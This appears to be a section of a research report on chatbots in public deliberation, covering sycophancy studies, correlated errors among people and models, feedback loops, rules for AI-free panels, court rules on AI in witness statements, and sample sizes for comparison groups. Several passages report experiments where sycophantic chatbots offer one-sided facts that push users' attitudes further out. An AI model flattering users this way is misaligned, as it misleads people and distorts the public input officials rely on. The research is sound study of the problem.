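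An assistant widens the spread of opinion when it takes a more extreme position than the user's. If it only agrees with the user, m equals x and nobody moves. Suppose its position is one and a half times as far from the neutral point, 5, as the user's. Someone at 3 hears the case for 2, and someone at 8 hears the case for 9.5. With w = 0.2, they move to 2.8 and 8.3. Leaving aside people too near the end of the scale to move that far, everyone ends up 10% further from neutral, and the standard deviation rises from 2.5 to 2.75. The average falls only from 4 to 3.9, so an official who looked only at averages would see almost no change.

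There is some evidence that this happens. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots' one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while their validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Someone looking for a neutral adviser may therefore choose one that takes their side.

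*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in those political experiments, but its own experiment found that an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot brought participants' decisions closer together. In it, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after chatting for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

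On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favored the user's initial leaning. Yet the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, from 1.03 without the chatbot. This is a reduction of about a fifth, much as the simple model predicts for w = 0.2. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of favorable considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared. Even then, the chatbot did not push the two sides further apart than they were without it. However, of 249 experts who answered a survey, 82% had predicted that chatting with a sycophantic AI would drive choices apart.

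In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the minority of opposing considerations mattered because many users had not thought of them. Their novelty may explain why results on political topics differ. Someone with a firm view on gun control has already heard the other side's main arguments, so a chatbot has less to teach them and its agreement may influence them more. In *DeliberationBench*, opinions on policy spread out slightly after conversations with ordinary chatbots, though that could have been chance. Few of the 30 decisions involved party politics, so this explanation remains a guess.

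If the guess is right, the same chatbot could narrow the range of opinion on an obscure planning rule and widen it on immigration. An organizer could find out only by measuring that range on each issue before and after participants use the chatbot.

### What correlated views are worth as evidence

A shared chatbot can weaken the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires without removing it altogether. If n people's judgments have the same error variance, σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of k independent judgments would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative:

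effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 people and ρ = 0.05, the effective number is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. Recruiting 10,000 people instead would hardly raise it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

People's errors can become correlated even if nobody copies a chatbot's answer. Suppose their errors are independent, each with variance σ², until everyone gives a weight of 0.2 to the same model and 0.8 to their own view. If the model's error also has variance σ², the shared part of each person's error has variance 0.04σ² and the individual part 0.64σ², so the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06.

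The formula applies when a public body treats people's views as evidence about something else, such as whether a bus route will work or what the public would think without the chatbot, but not when it surveys what people think now. Even if everyone in a city has adopted the same chatbot's opinion, a random sample of 1,000 will still measure current opinion in the city with the usual precision.

Researchers have applied the formula to panels of AI models that grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models with an average correlation of 0.206 were worth about 3.5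 independent judges. There, 79% of results were statistically significant under a test that treated the votes as independent, compared with 52% under a test that did not. An official who treats 1,000 chatbot-assisted comments as 1,000 separate judgments risks similar overconfidence.

Consulting several companies' models may add little, because their errors are correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. These are older models, and the training data for some of them probably included some of the answers, but the correlation stayed the same after Spiro removed the questions suspected of this.

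Human judgments are correlated even without AI, which weakens the argument against it. Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A group of 1,000 people is equivalent to only about ten independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.1, or about three at 0.3. The relevant question is how much correlation AI adds, and a chatbot that corrects a common mistake could even reduce it.

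Spiro compared a forecasting community's predictions just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with its predictions a few months later. The predictions had moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than the true outcomes would explain. This is only weak evidence that AI has no effect, because the analysis had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Also, few people had used chatbots for long by then, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

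Losing reasons can matter more than correlated ratings, especially in notice-and-comment rulemaking, where an agency has to answer a good argument even if only one person makes it. Suppose one resident in 200 knows that a proposed bus stop floods every winter. If 1,000 residents write in unaided, the chance that nobody mentions the flooding is below 1%. If 900 of them instead send a chatbot's reasons, which don't include the flooding, only 100 still give their own reasons, and the chance that nobody mentions it rises to about 61%.

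### Feedback between people and models

The simple model treats m as fixed, but developers train models on what people write and on how they rate answers. In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people each glimpsed 100 groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then judged more faces, giving an initial answer before seeing the program's. These initial answers drifted from 50% sad to 61% by the final round. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

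The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When nothing else predicts an answer, the best strategy is always to guess the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels, 53% of them "sad". It then answered "sad" every time. Something similar could happen with political opinions. If 53% of people favor a proposal and nothing in the training data shows who they are, a model that learns to give the most likely answer will always favor it and never express the view of the other 47%.

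Such a loop could arise if a company trained a chatbot on one year's public input and participants consulted that chatbot before giving the next year's. With w = 0.2 and m = 7, five rounds would move the average from 4 to 6.0 and cut the standard deviation from 2.5 to 0.8. That calculation assumes each shift lasts until the next round, but the change in values that Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared within one task. The experiment with faces also used hundreds of quick judgments and a program with one clear bias, conditions very different from those of an annual consultation. Feedback is not always harmful, since people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate.

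### Whether authorization suffers too

In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau discussed votes as a way to discover the general will, roughly what is good for the community as a whole. He thought that if well-informed citizens decided without communicating, their small differences would cancel out and reveal it. When citizens form factions, he argued, there are in effect only as many votes as factions. A thousand people who follow one chatbot might seem to be such a faction, but Rousseau's argument is about votes as evidence, and it resembles the argument behind the effective number.

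However, a thousand of Hobbes's authors who agree for the same reason have still given a thousand permissions. Elections likewise count a married couple as two voters, even if their errors correlate at 0.5 and the formula would count them as 1.33. If 60 of the health ministry's 100 panel members vote yes after asking the same chatbot, the ministry can truthfully claim that 60 members agreed, but not that 60 people independently judged the plan to be safe.

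The distinction is less clear for a minipublic that only advises, because much of its standing depends on how well its conclusions represent the wider public's. It loses some of that standing if its conclusions mostly reflect one model's leanings.

A shared model also gives its developer power over the result. In the worked example, support rose to 42% when the model favored 7. If the developer had made it favor 1, support would have fallen to 21%, with the same public and the same weight of 0.2. Each person would still have one vote, but one company's decision would have moved a fifth of the votes. The danger comes from the shift in the average and would be just as great if the spread of opinion had not changed, so measuring homogenization would not detect it.

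Convergence is not always a loss. Luskin and colleagues propose comparing people's attitudes with those they would hold after unlimited information and reflection. By this standard, convergence is harmful only if it takes people further from those attitudes. Suppose 30 panel members drop their opposition to the Medicaid work requirement when a chatbot tells them that it exempts new mothers. The panel's views have converged, but only because these members corrected a mistake they shared. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, too, people's choices moved closer together while their answers to factual problems improved.

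Converging on priorities is different. If a chatbot always lists cost before privacy, and 1,000 people come to give cost more weight as a result, the chatbot has not corrected any mistake. The public body wanted to know how people weigh the two, but their responses now partly reflect the order of the chatbot's lists.

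## AI-free deliberation and the alternatives to it

A public body that doesn't want one chatbot to shape a thousand responses could keep AI out of its whole process or part of it, such as a single afternoon. In an AI-free stage, participants may not use AI and organizers supply no AI-made material. Organizers can instead restrict AI without banning it.

### Five possible rules

Suppose the health ministry brings its 100 panel members together for two weekends, a month apart, before they vote on whether a public chatbot may give medical advice. Under a full ban, members could not use AI for anything related to the topic from the invitation to the final vote, and the ministry could not use it to write briefings or summarize discussions. A rule that only the meetings be AI-free would keep AI out of both weekends but let members prepare at home however they liked.

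The ministry could instead ask for a recorded first judgment. Before using AI on the topic, members would write down their position, their reasons and how sure they were. After that, they could use AI freely. A facts-only rule would let members ask AI what the proposal would do, but not ask it which option is better or have it write for them. The most permissive rule, free use with disclosure, would let members use AI for anything if they reported how they used it.

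| Rule | What it protects | How to enforce it | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Learning, weighing and wording during the process | Supervision in the room; only trust at home | People who rely on AI to read, write or translate |
| AI-free meetings | Discussion among members and the final vote | Members put their devices away | The same people, but only during meetings |
| Recorded first judgment | A record of each member's view before AI | Members write it at the start of the first meeting | Slow writers and people new to the topic |
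| Facts only | Members' own priorities and words | A restricted chatbot in the room; only trust at home | People who find writing hard |
| Free use with disclosure | The ministry's ability to interpret the input | Honest answers | People who expect others to discount AI-assisted views |

The ministry can combine these. Members could record an initial judgment on the first morning, use AI at home during the month, and vote at an AI-free meeting.

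A facts-only rule is the hardest to apply, because the answer to a factual question can include judgments about which facts matter. If a member asks a chatbot "What are the main risks of medical chatbots?", the answer will include some risks, leave out others, and list them in a particular order. The ministry could supply a chatbot that doesn't recommend an option, but its answers would still be selective, and a member could ask a different chatbot for a recommendation at home.

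Disclosure is limited because people can report only what they noticed. Most writers in the autocomplete experiments denied that the assistant had influenced them, and they would presumably have said the same on a disclosure form. "I used ChatGPT" can also mean anything from correcting a comma to choosing between yes and no. It would be more useful to ask members what they wanted from the chatbot and whether they had made up their minds before using it.

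Even a full ban on AI has to define AI, because search engines now often write answers to questions. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (Preston, 2025), a practice note for the Land and Environment Court in New South Wales, Australia, exempts search engines that return a list of websites but not those that write "an apparently personalised textual answer". A panel member who searches the web on her phone may get a list of websites and a written answer on the same page.

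In an open consultation, an agency can't enforce most of these rules because it can't watch people write at home. Asking people to follow them can still discourage some AI use, as it may have done in paid surveys. Organizers have a real choice of rules mainly in minipublics, whose members meet in person.

### What an AI-free meeting protects

One argument for AI-free meetings is that members have to give each other their reasons, so they can correct each other's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot wrongly told Helen, when she was alone, that doctors would review its medical advice. When she repeats the claim in a group of eight, someone may know better. If each of the other seven has an independent 20% chance of spotting the mistake, there is about a 79% chance that at least one will. If all seven asked the same chatbot and believed it, the chance is close to zero. The meeting therefore works best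 as a check when members have prepared from different sources, which unrestricted preparation at home doesn't guarantee.

An AI-free vote also makes it more likely that the member made the final choice. The ministry chose its members to judge for themselves, so it has good reason to stop them from asking a chatbot how to vote at the last minute. That reason is stronger when the chatbot's developer has a stake in the decision. Here, the developer hopes to sell the ministry a medical chatbot, so it should not be advising the people who decide whether to allow one.

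However, chatbots can still influence the discussion through members who use them at home. Someone could have 20 conversations with a chatbot during the month at home and repeat its best arguments at the meeting. The other members would at least hear those arguments and could answer them, as they could with arguments from a newspaper.

### Practice in civic skills

AI may also leave participants with less practice in deliberating. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, argue that assemblies build skills that democracy needs, and that people lose these skills if they don't use them. They name seven skills, including "vulnerability", by which they mean sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and feeling the weight of other people's experiences. For each skill, they distinguish uses of AI that replace it from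 uses that strengthen it.

| Skill | Replacing it with AI | Strengthening it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Inferring a member's position from demographic data | Asking members what they value and where they feel torn |
| Reasoning | Weighing competing claims for members | Turning a dense briefing into audio, video or pictures |
| Dialogue | Drafting a member's contribution | Translating or captioning what others say |
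| Vulnerability | Softening harsh remarks before others hear them | Pointing out a strong objection the group has passed over |
| Collaboration | Presenting a finished summary as "what you said" | Offering a rough summary for the group to revise |
| Imagination | Describing the future for members to discuss | Finding earlier attempts to solve similar problems |
| Facilitation | Deciding who speaks when | Giving a novice facilitator private prompts |

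The distinction between tools that complement a skill and tools that compete with it comes from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool complements a skill if people keep the skill when the tool is taken away, as they keep arithmetic after training on an abacus, and competes with it if the skill gets worse. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools have not been tested this way, so they classify them largely by argument. They cite an experiment in which people used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks and then did worse without it. This is some evidence that using AI can worsen performance in the short term, but it doesn't show that AI weakens people's ability to listen to a neighbor.

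Chwalisz and colleagues do not want organizers to ban AI. They think using it for transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling does almost no harm to these skills. Having AI draft a first summary or filter the questions for experts takes away some practice, but they think this may be worth it when resources are short. They object much more to having AI make sense of a discussion, which one facilitator called "the heart of the process".

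The paper's example of a good summary comes from Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg, where a 40-member assembly worked in seven languages. Software from the company Dembrane gave members a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after facilitators had reviewed it. Dembrane's chief executive is one of the paper's four authors, so the praise is not independent.

Some tools are hard to classify. In Japan, assembly members use an AI tool called Cartographer after hearing from an expert. They answer its questions about what they think and what they don't yet understand, and each table reviews its members' answers on a screen before the discussion starts. Chwalisz and colleagues consider this good for self-reflection, but they also quote one of the tool's developers, Shutaro Aoyama, who worries that such a system can make people's thoughts coherent for them and hand the result back "as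 if it were self-expression".

The argument from skills is weaker when the question is authorization. A member who let AI summarize the discussion may have learned less about summarizing, but her vote can still be her own. Practice benefits her, and perhaps the next group she joins, but it isn't a condition for this panel's decision.

The benefit to society is also small unless assemblies become much more common. Chwalisz and colleagues count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. If each had 100 members, about 100,000 people have taken part, or one for every 80,000 people now alive. Members do talk about politics more with family and colleagues afterwards, according to research the paper cites, and Chwalisz and colleagues want many more assemblies. For now, schools and workplaces could give far more people this practice than any rule about AI in assemblies.

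### Whether people want AI in the process

People may be less willing to join a process that uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans conducted in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six of 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarizing contributions and translating. The survey randomly attributed three of the six to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and how good the process seemed.

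Attributing a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and rated quality by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". The effect is small and concerns a hypothetical event, and saying yes in a survey takes far less effort than giving up a weekend to attend.

Who the penalty deters may matter more. Respondents who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no penalty, so the drop came mainly from people skeptical of it. Losing some of these skeptics might not matter much for a panel on cycle lanes, but a panel on medical chatbots would lose the people most likely to vote no. Weighting by age and education would not fix this, because the divide doesn't follow the usual social divisions.

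Respondents also disliked having AI summarize, highlight or organize participants' arguments, but they accepted it about as readily as a person for checking facts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising, because they think AI is less suited to checking facts than to summarizing. Perhaps people object more to having AI interpret their views for others than to having it check facts. The researchers had not planned this comparison between tasks, so it needs confirmation.

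The experiment covered AI that does the organizers' work, so it provides no direct evidence about participants' own chatbots. Banning those chatbots could put off a different group, the people who depend on them. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people could come to view AI more favorably after trying it in a real discussion.

### What a ban costs

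AI-free rules are hardest on people who need help to take part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that ordinary town halls already favor people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers and non-native speakers. They see translation, text-to-speech and simpler language as ways to include people these meetings leave out. For example, a blind panel member may use AI to describe a chart in the briefing. If the ministry bans the tool and offers no replacement, she loses access to evidence the other members have.

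Human helpers can replace some of this, but they are expensive. Seven languages make 21 pairs, so an assembly like the one in Esch-sur-Alzette would need a large team of interpreters or would have to translate everything through a common language. Few towns can afford that for 40 people.

The obvious remedy is an exemption, which could be modeled on election law. Under the US Voting Rights Act, voters who need help because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write may choose almost anyone to help them, but not their employer or an officer of their union. A panel could similarly allow translation and reading aids but exclude tools from a company with a stake in the decision. If the ministry offered these aids to everyone, members would not have to explain a disability to strangers.

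The exemption should probably not extend to rewriting. Translating a member's remarks is different from asking a chatbot to "put my notes into good English", since even light polishing changed how readers saw a writer. The ministry could keep a recording of the original remarks so someone can correct a bad translation. Simplifying a briefing leaves things out, so an organizer should check the simple version before members read it.

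Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI suggested rephrasings to people discussing politics across party lines. The conversations improved and the participants' policy views didn't shift, so some help with wording may be harmless. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from carefully designed settings, and they want AI help to be optional. They are less convincing when they present the choice as one between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to keep people engaged, because an organizer can use neither and instead provide a room, a printed briefing and two experts.

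How much information panel members would lose if chatbots were banned depends on what they could use instead. People who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web, so a panel that bans chatbots but allows web searches may lose little. But California voters who could question a chatbot about the official voter guide learned more than those who had only the guide. Panel members can question experts in person, but a panel of 100 doesn't have time for each member to ask 20 questions.

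Enforcement at home is a more serious problem. If 40 of the 100 members use a chatbot despite the ban, the 60 who obey it have less help than the other 40. Those 40 also have a reason to hide where they got their arguments. If the rules allowed chatbots, a member might say "ChatGPT told me this, is it right?" and be corrected. Under a ban, she is more likely to present the claim as something she knows.

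A ban also comes too late to affect members' earlier everyday use of AI. Some will have asked chatbots about their own symptoms for years before being invited, and those conversations will have shaped their views on medical chatbots. The experts may use AI as well. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from a body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role. The ministry could forbid its speakers to use AI, but it would have to trust them to comply.

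Most of these problems come from a full ban. If only the meetings are AI-free, nobody has to police members' homes. Access exemptions answer much of the objection about disability and language, provided organizers budget for them. For a minipublic that meets in person, keeping AI out of the discussions and the vote seems a reasonable default. Restricting what members may consult in the month between meetings is much harder to justify.

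### Witnesses and jurors

Courts have long required some people to speak or judge for themselves, and several now apply this to AI. In New South Wales, the Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23 forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references. These documents should reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content" (NSW Government Gazette, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nobody may use AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, and the statement must disclose that AI was not used to generate it. The practice note allows AI in preparatory work. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) adopted the same rules from 12 January 2026.

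The Land and Environment Court's parallel note exempts spelling and grammar correction, transcription and translation. It also lets lawyers write legal arguments with AI if the author verifies, without relying only on AI, that every cited case exists and is relevant. It makes sense to treat legal arguments differently from witness evidence, because an argument's merit depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it, while a witness's account of a car crash has value because she saw the crash.

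England and Wales have recommendations but no rule yet. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council proposed that lawyers declare that they have not used AI to generate or rephrase the content of trial witness statements. It saw no need for such a declaration about legal arguments if a named lawyer took responsibility for them. It also asked whether parties should be able to use public machine translation if they name the tool, since the other side could then check the result against the original.

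Respondents to a Civil Justice Council consultation disagreed about the use of AI in witness statements. Some feared that AI could change evidence in ways that nobody would immediately notice, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026). But the council's working group wondered whether cross-examination and the witness's signed statement of truth were already enough of a safeguard.

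In October the council recommended requiring witnesses of fact to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). Expert witnesses would have to give enough detail about their use of AI for the other side to test their evidence. A rules committee still has to draft the practice direction.

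Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are concerned the word "influenced" could cover even routine preparation and research. The ministry would have the same difficulty with a facts-only rule. If a witness asks a chatbot what "hydroplaning" means and then uses the term in her statement, AI has arguably influenced the substance even though she wrote every sentence herself.

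Jurors face broader restrictions. In England and Wales, the Juries Act 1974, as amended in 2015, makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for jurors to research their case during the trial. The Act counts asking a question and searching the internet as ways of seeking information, so it seems to cover a juror who asks a chatbot about the facts of the case. Judges in the United States likewise tell jurors to decide only on the evidence they hear in court. These restrictions are older than chatbots and also apply to other outside sources, such as newspaper archives.

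The comparison with courts works for some public input. A resident who tells the council that she waited an hour for a night bus is a witness, and the New South Wales rule, which exempts translation, would suit her. A hospital that asks patients what happened to them could reasonably ask for answers without AI-generated content.

The analogy to witness testimony fails when a council asks a resident what should happen next. Courts shield testimony because new information can distort a witness's memory of a past event, but a resident is supposed to change her mind if she learns something relevant. Shielding her opinion in the same way would keep out the briefing and the experts as well as the chatbot.

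Panel members resemble jurors because organizers choose them by lot to hear evidence and decide together. But the ban on jurors doing their own research protects the parties to a trial, who must be able to answer everything the jury relies on. A decision about a bus route has no defendant, and the council can usually change the route the next year. A jury-style rule would also have to ban newspapers and conversations about the topic at home, which few people would accept for an assembly that meets over several months.

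Courts can also enforce their rules in ways that public bodies can't. A lawyer who misleads a judge risks their career, and the opposing side has an incentive to expose a false declaration. Even so, the Civil Justice Council considers it particularly difficult to regulate people who represent themselves. They have no professional regulator, and the council doesn't want to discourage them from using AI, because it can improve their access to justice. Its final report called for urgent work on guidance for them. Most people who respond to a consultation are in a similar position.

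### Judging unaided first

An experiment in Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gives some reason to doubt that people can protect a view simply by writing it down before consulting AI. The experiment used the same picture-diagnosis task as their later work on warnings.

Vicente and Matute expected that people who first did the task alone would later be better at resisting a biased AI. They randomly divided 197 participants into two groups. One group diagnosed 40 pictures unaided and then 40 with the AI's recommendations, and the other did the same in the opposite order. Again, the AI was always wrong about one type of picture.

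People who began unaided got only 7% of those pictures wrong, so they were able to do the task. Once they started using the AI, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as in the group that had used it from the start, so practicing without it had given them no measurable protection. Across the experiment, about 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

The participants who began with the AI resemble panel members who prepare with a chatbot and then meet without one. After the AI was turned off, they still got 33% of those pictures wrong. Of five other pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, they classified an average of 3.7 in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used the AI. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the error rate fell from 35% to 18% once the AI was off, but it was only 5% among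 people who never had AI help. An AI-free meeting held immediately after AI use may therefore remove only part of the AI's influence.

Participants in this experiment practiced on some pictures and then used the AI on others, whereas a panel member who records a first judgment would write down her view on the same question she later discusses with a chatbot. Recording it first might make her more resistant to the chatbot, or just more stubborn. In the experiment with faces, people answered each question before seeing the program's answer, and their initial answers still drifted toward its bias over several rounds.

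A participant's first judgment is more useful for showing how their view changed than for protecting it from influence. Before the final vote, the ministry could show Helen that she began at 3 out of 10 and is now at 7, and ask her what changed her mind. The ministry should keep first judgments private and accept "I don't know" as an answer, because people who have announced a position to the group may feel obliged to defend it.

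### An AI-free comparison group

Even if Helen's rating rose from 3 to 7 after she used a chatbot, it might have risen anyway. To measure what AI adds, the ministry could randomly assign half the panel to work without AI and give both halves the same briefing, experts and timetable. If the two halves' final ratings differed by more than chance could explain, AI would be the likely cause.

Panels are often too small for this to work well. With n people in each group, the smallest difference in average ratings that the comparison can reliably detect is about

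2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

The 2.8 reflects two conventions. Researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and they want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, a comparison of groups of 100 can reliably detect a shift of about one point. Detecting a shift half that size takes four times as many people.

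| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Average rating moves by 1 point | about 100 |
| Average rating moves by 0.5 points | about 390 |
| Standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 2.0 | about 160 |
| Support rises from 34% to 42% | about 570 |

The last two rows use the changes from the worked example in which participants gave a chatbot a weight of 0.2. That chatbot moved the average by 0.6 points, and a comparison with 100 people per group would miss a shift of that size more than half the time. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members in total, according to Enríquez and colleagues. Splitting the ministry's panel would leave 50 people in each group, enough to detect only shifts of about 1.4 points or more. A comparison within Meta's forum, which had 1,545 participants, could in principle have detected a shift of about 0.4 points.

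Small-group discussion raises these numbers because people who talk together tend to end up with similar views. The ministry would also have to assign whole tables to each condition, since one AI user could pass the chatbot's arguments to everyone at the table. If each table has m people whose final views have a correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight people per table and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.35, so detecting a half-point shift takes about 530 people per condition instead of 390.

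Recording participants' first judgments reduces the number of people a study needs, because researchers can adjust for where each person started. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.7, the study needs about half as many people. Secret chatbot use increases the number. If 30% of the AI-free group use chatbots anyway and respond as the AI-assisted group does, a one-point effect will look like 0.7 points, and the ministry will need about twice as many people to detect it.

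With so few participants, the ministry should not take a small difference as proof that AI had no influence. If two groups of 100 differ by 0.2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. Several towns could pool results from panels on the same question. Even a large comparison would measure only the effect of using AI during the process, since members of both groups may have used chatbots for years before it.

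A difference in views between the group that used AI and the group that didn't would not show which group judged better. If the AI group ended up one point more favorable to medical chatbots, its members might have learned something true or absorbed the developer's optimism. A factual quiz would help distinguish these explanations, as would telling members about the difference and asking whether they still held their view.

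Splitting the panel also gives its members unequal help, which conflicts with Dahl's requirement of equal opportunities to learn. The ministry could measure both groups at the end of the second weekend, then tell everyone the results, let the AI-free group use the chatbot, and hold the binding vote a week later. The earlier measurement would still show what AI had changed, and every member would have access to the same help before voting.
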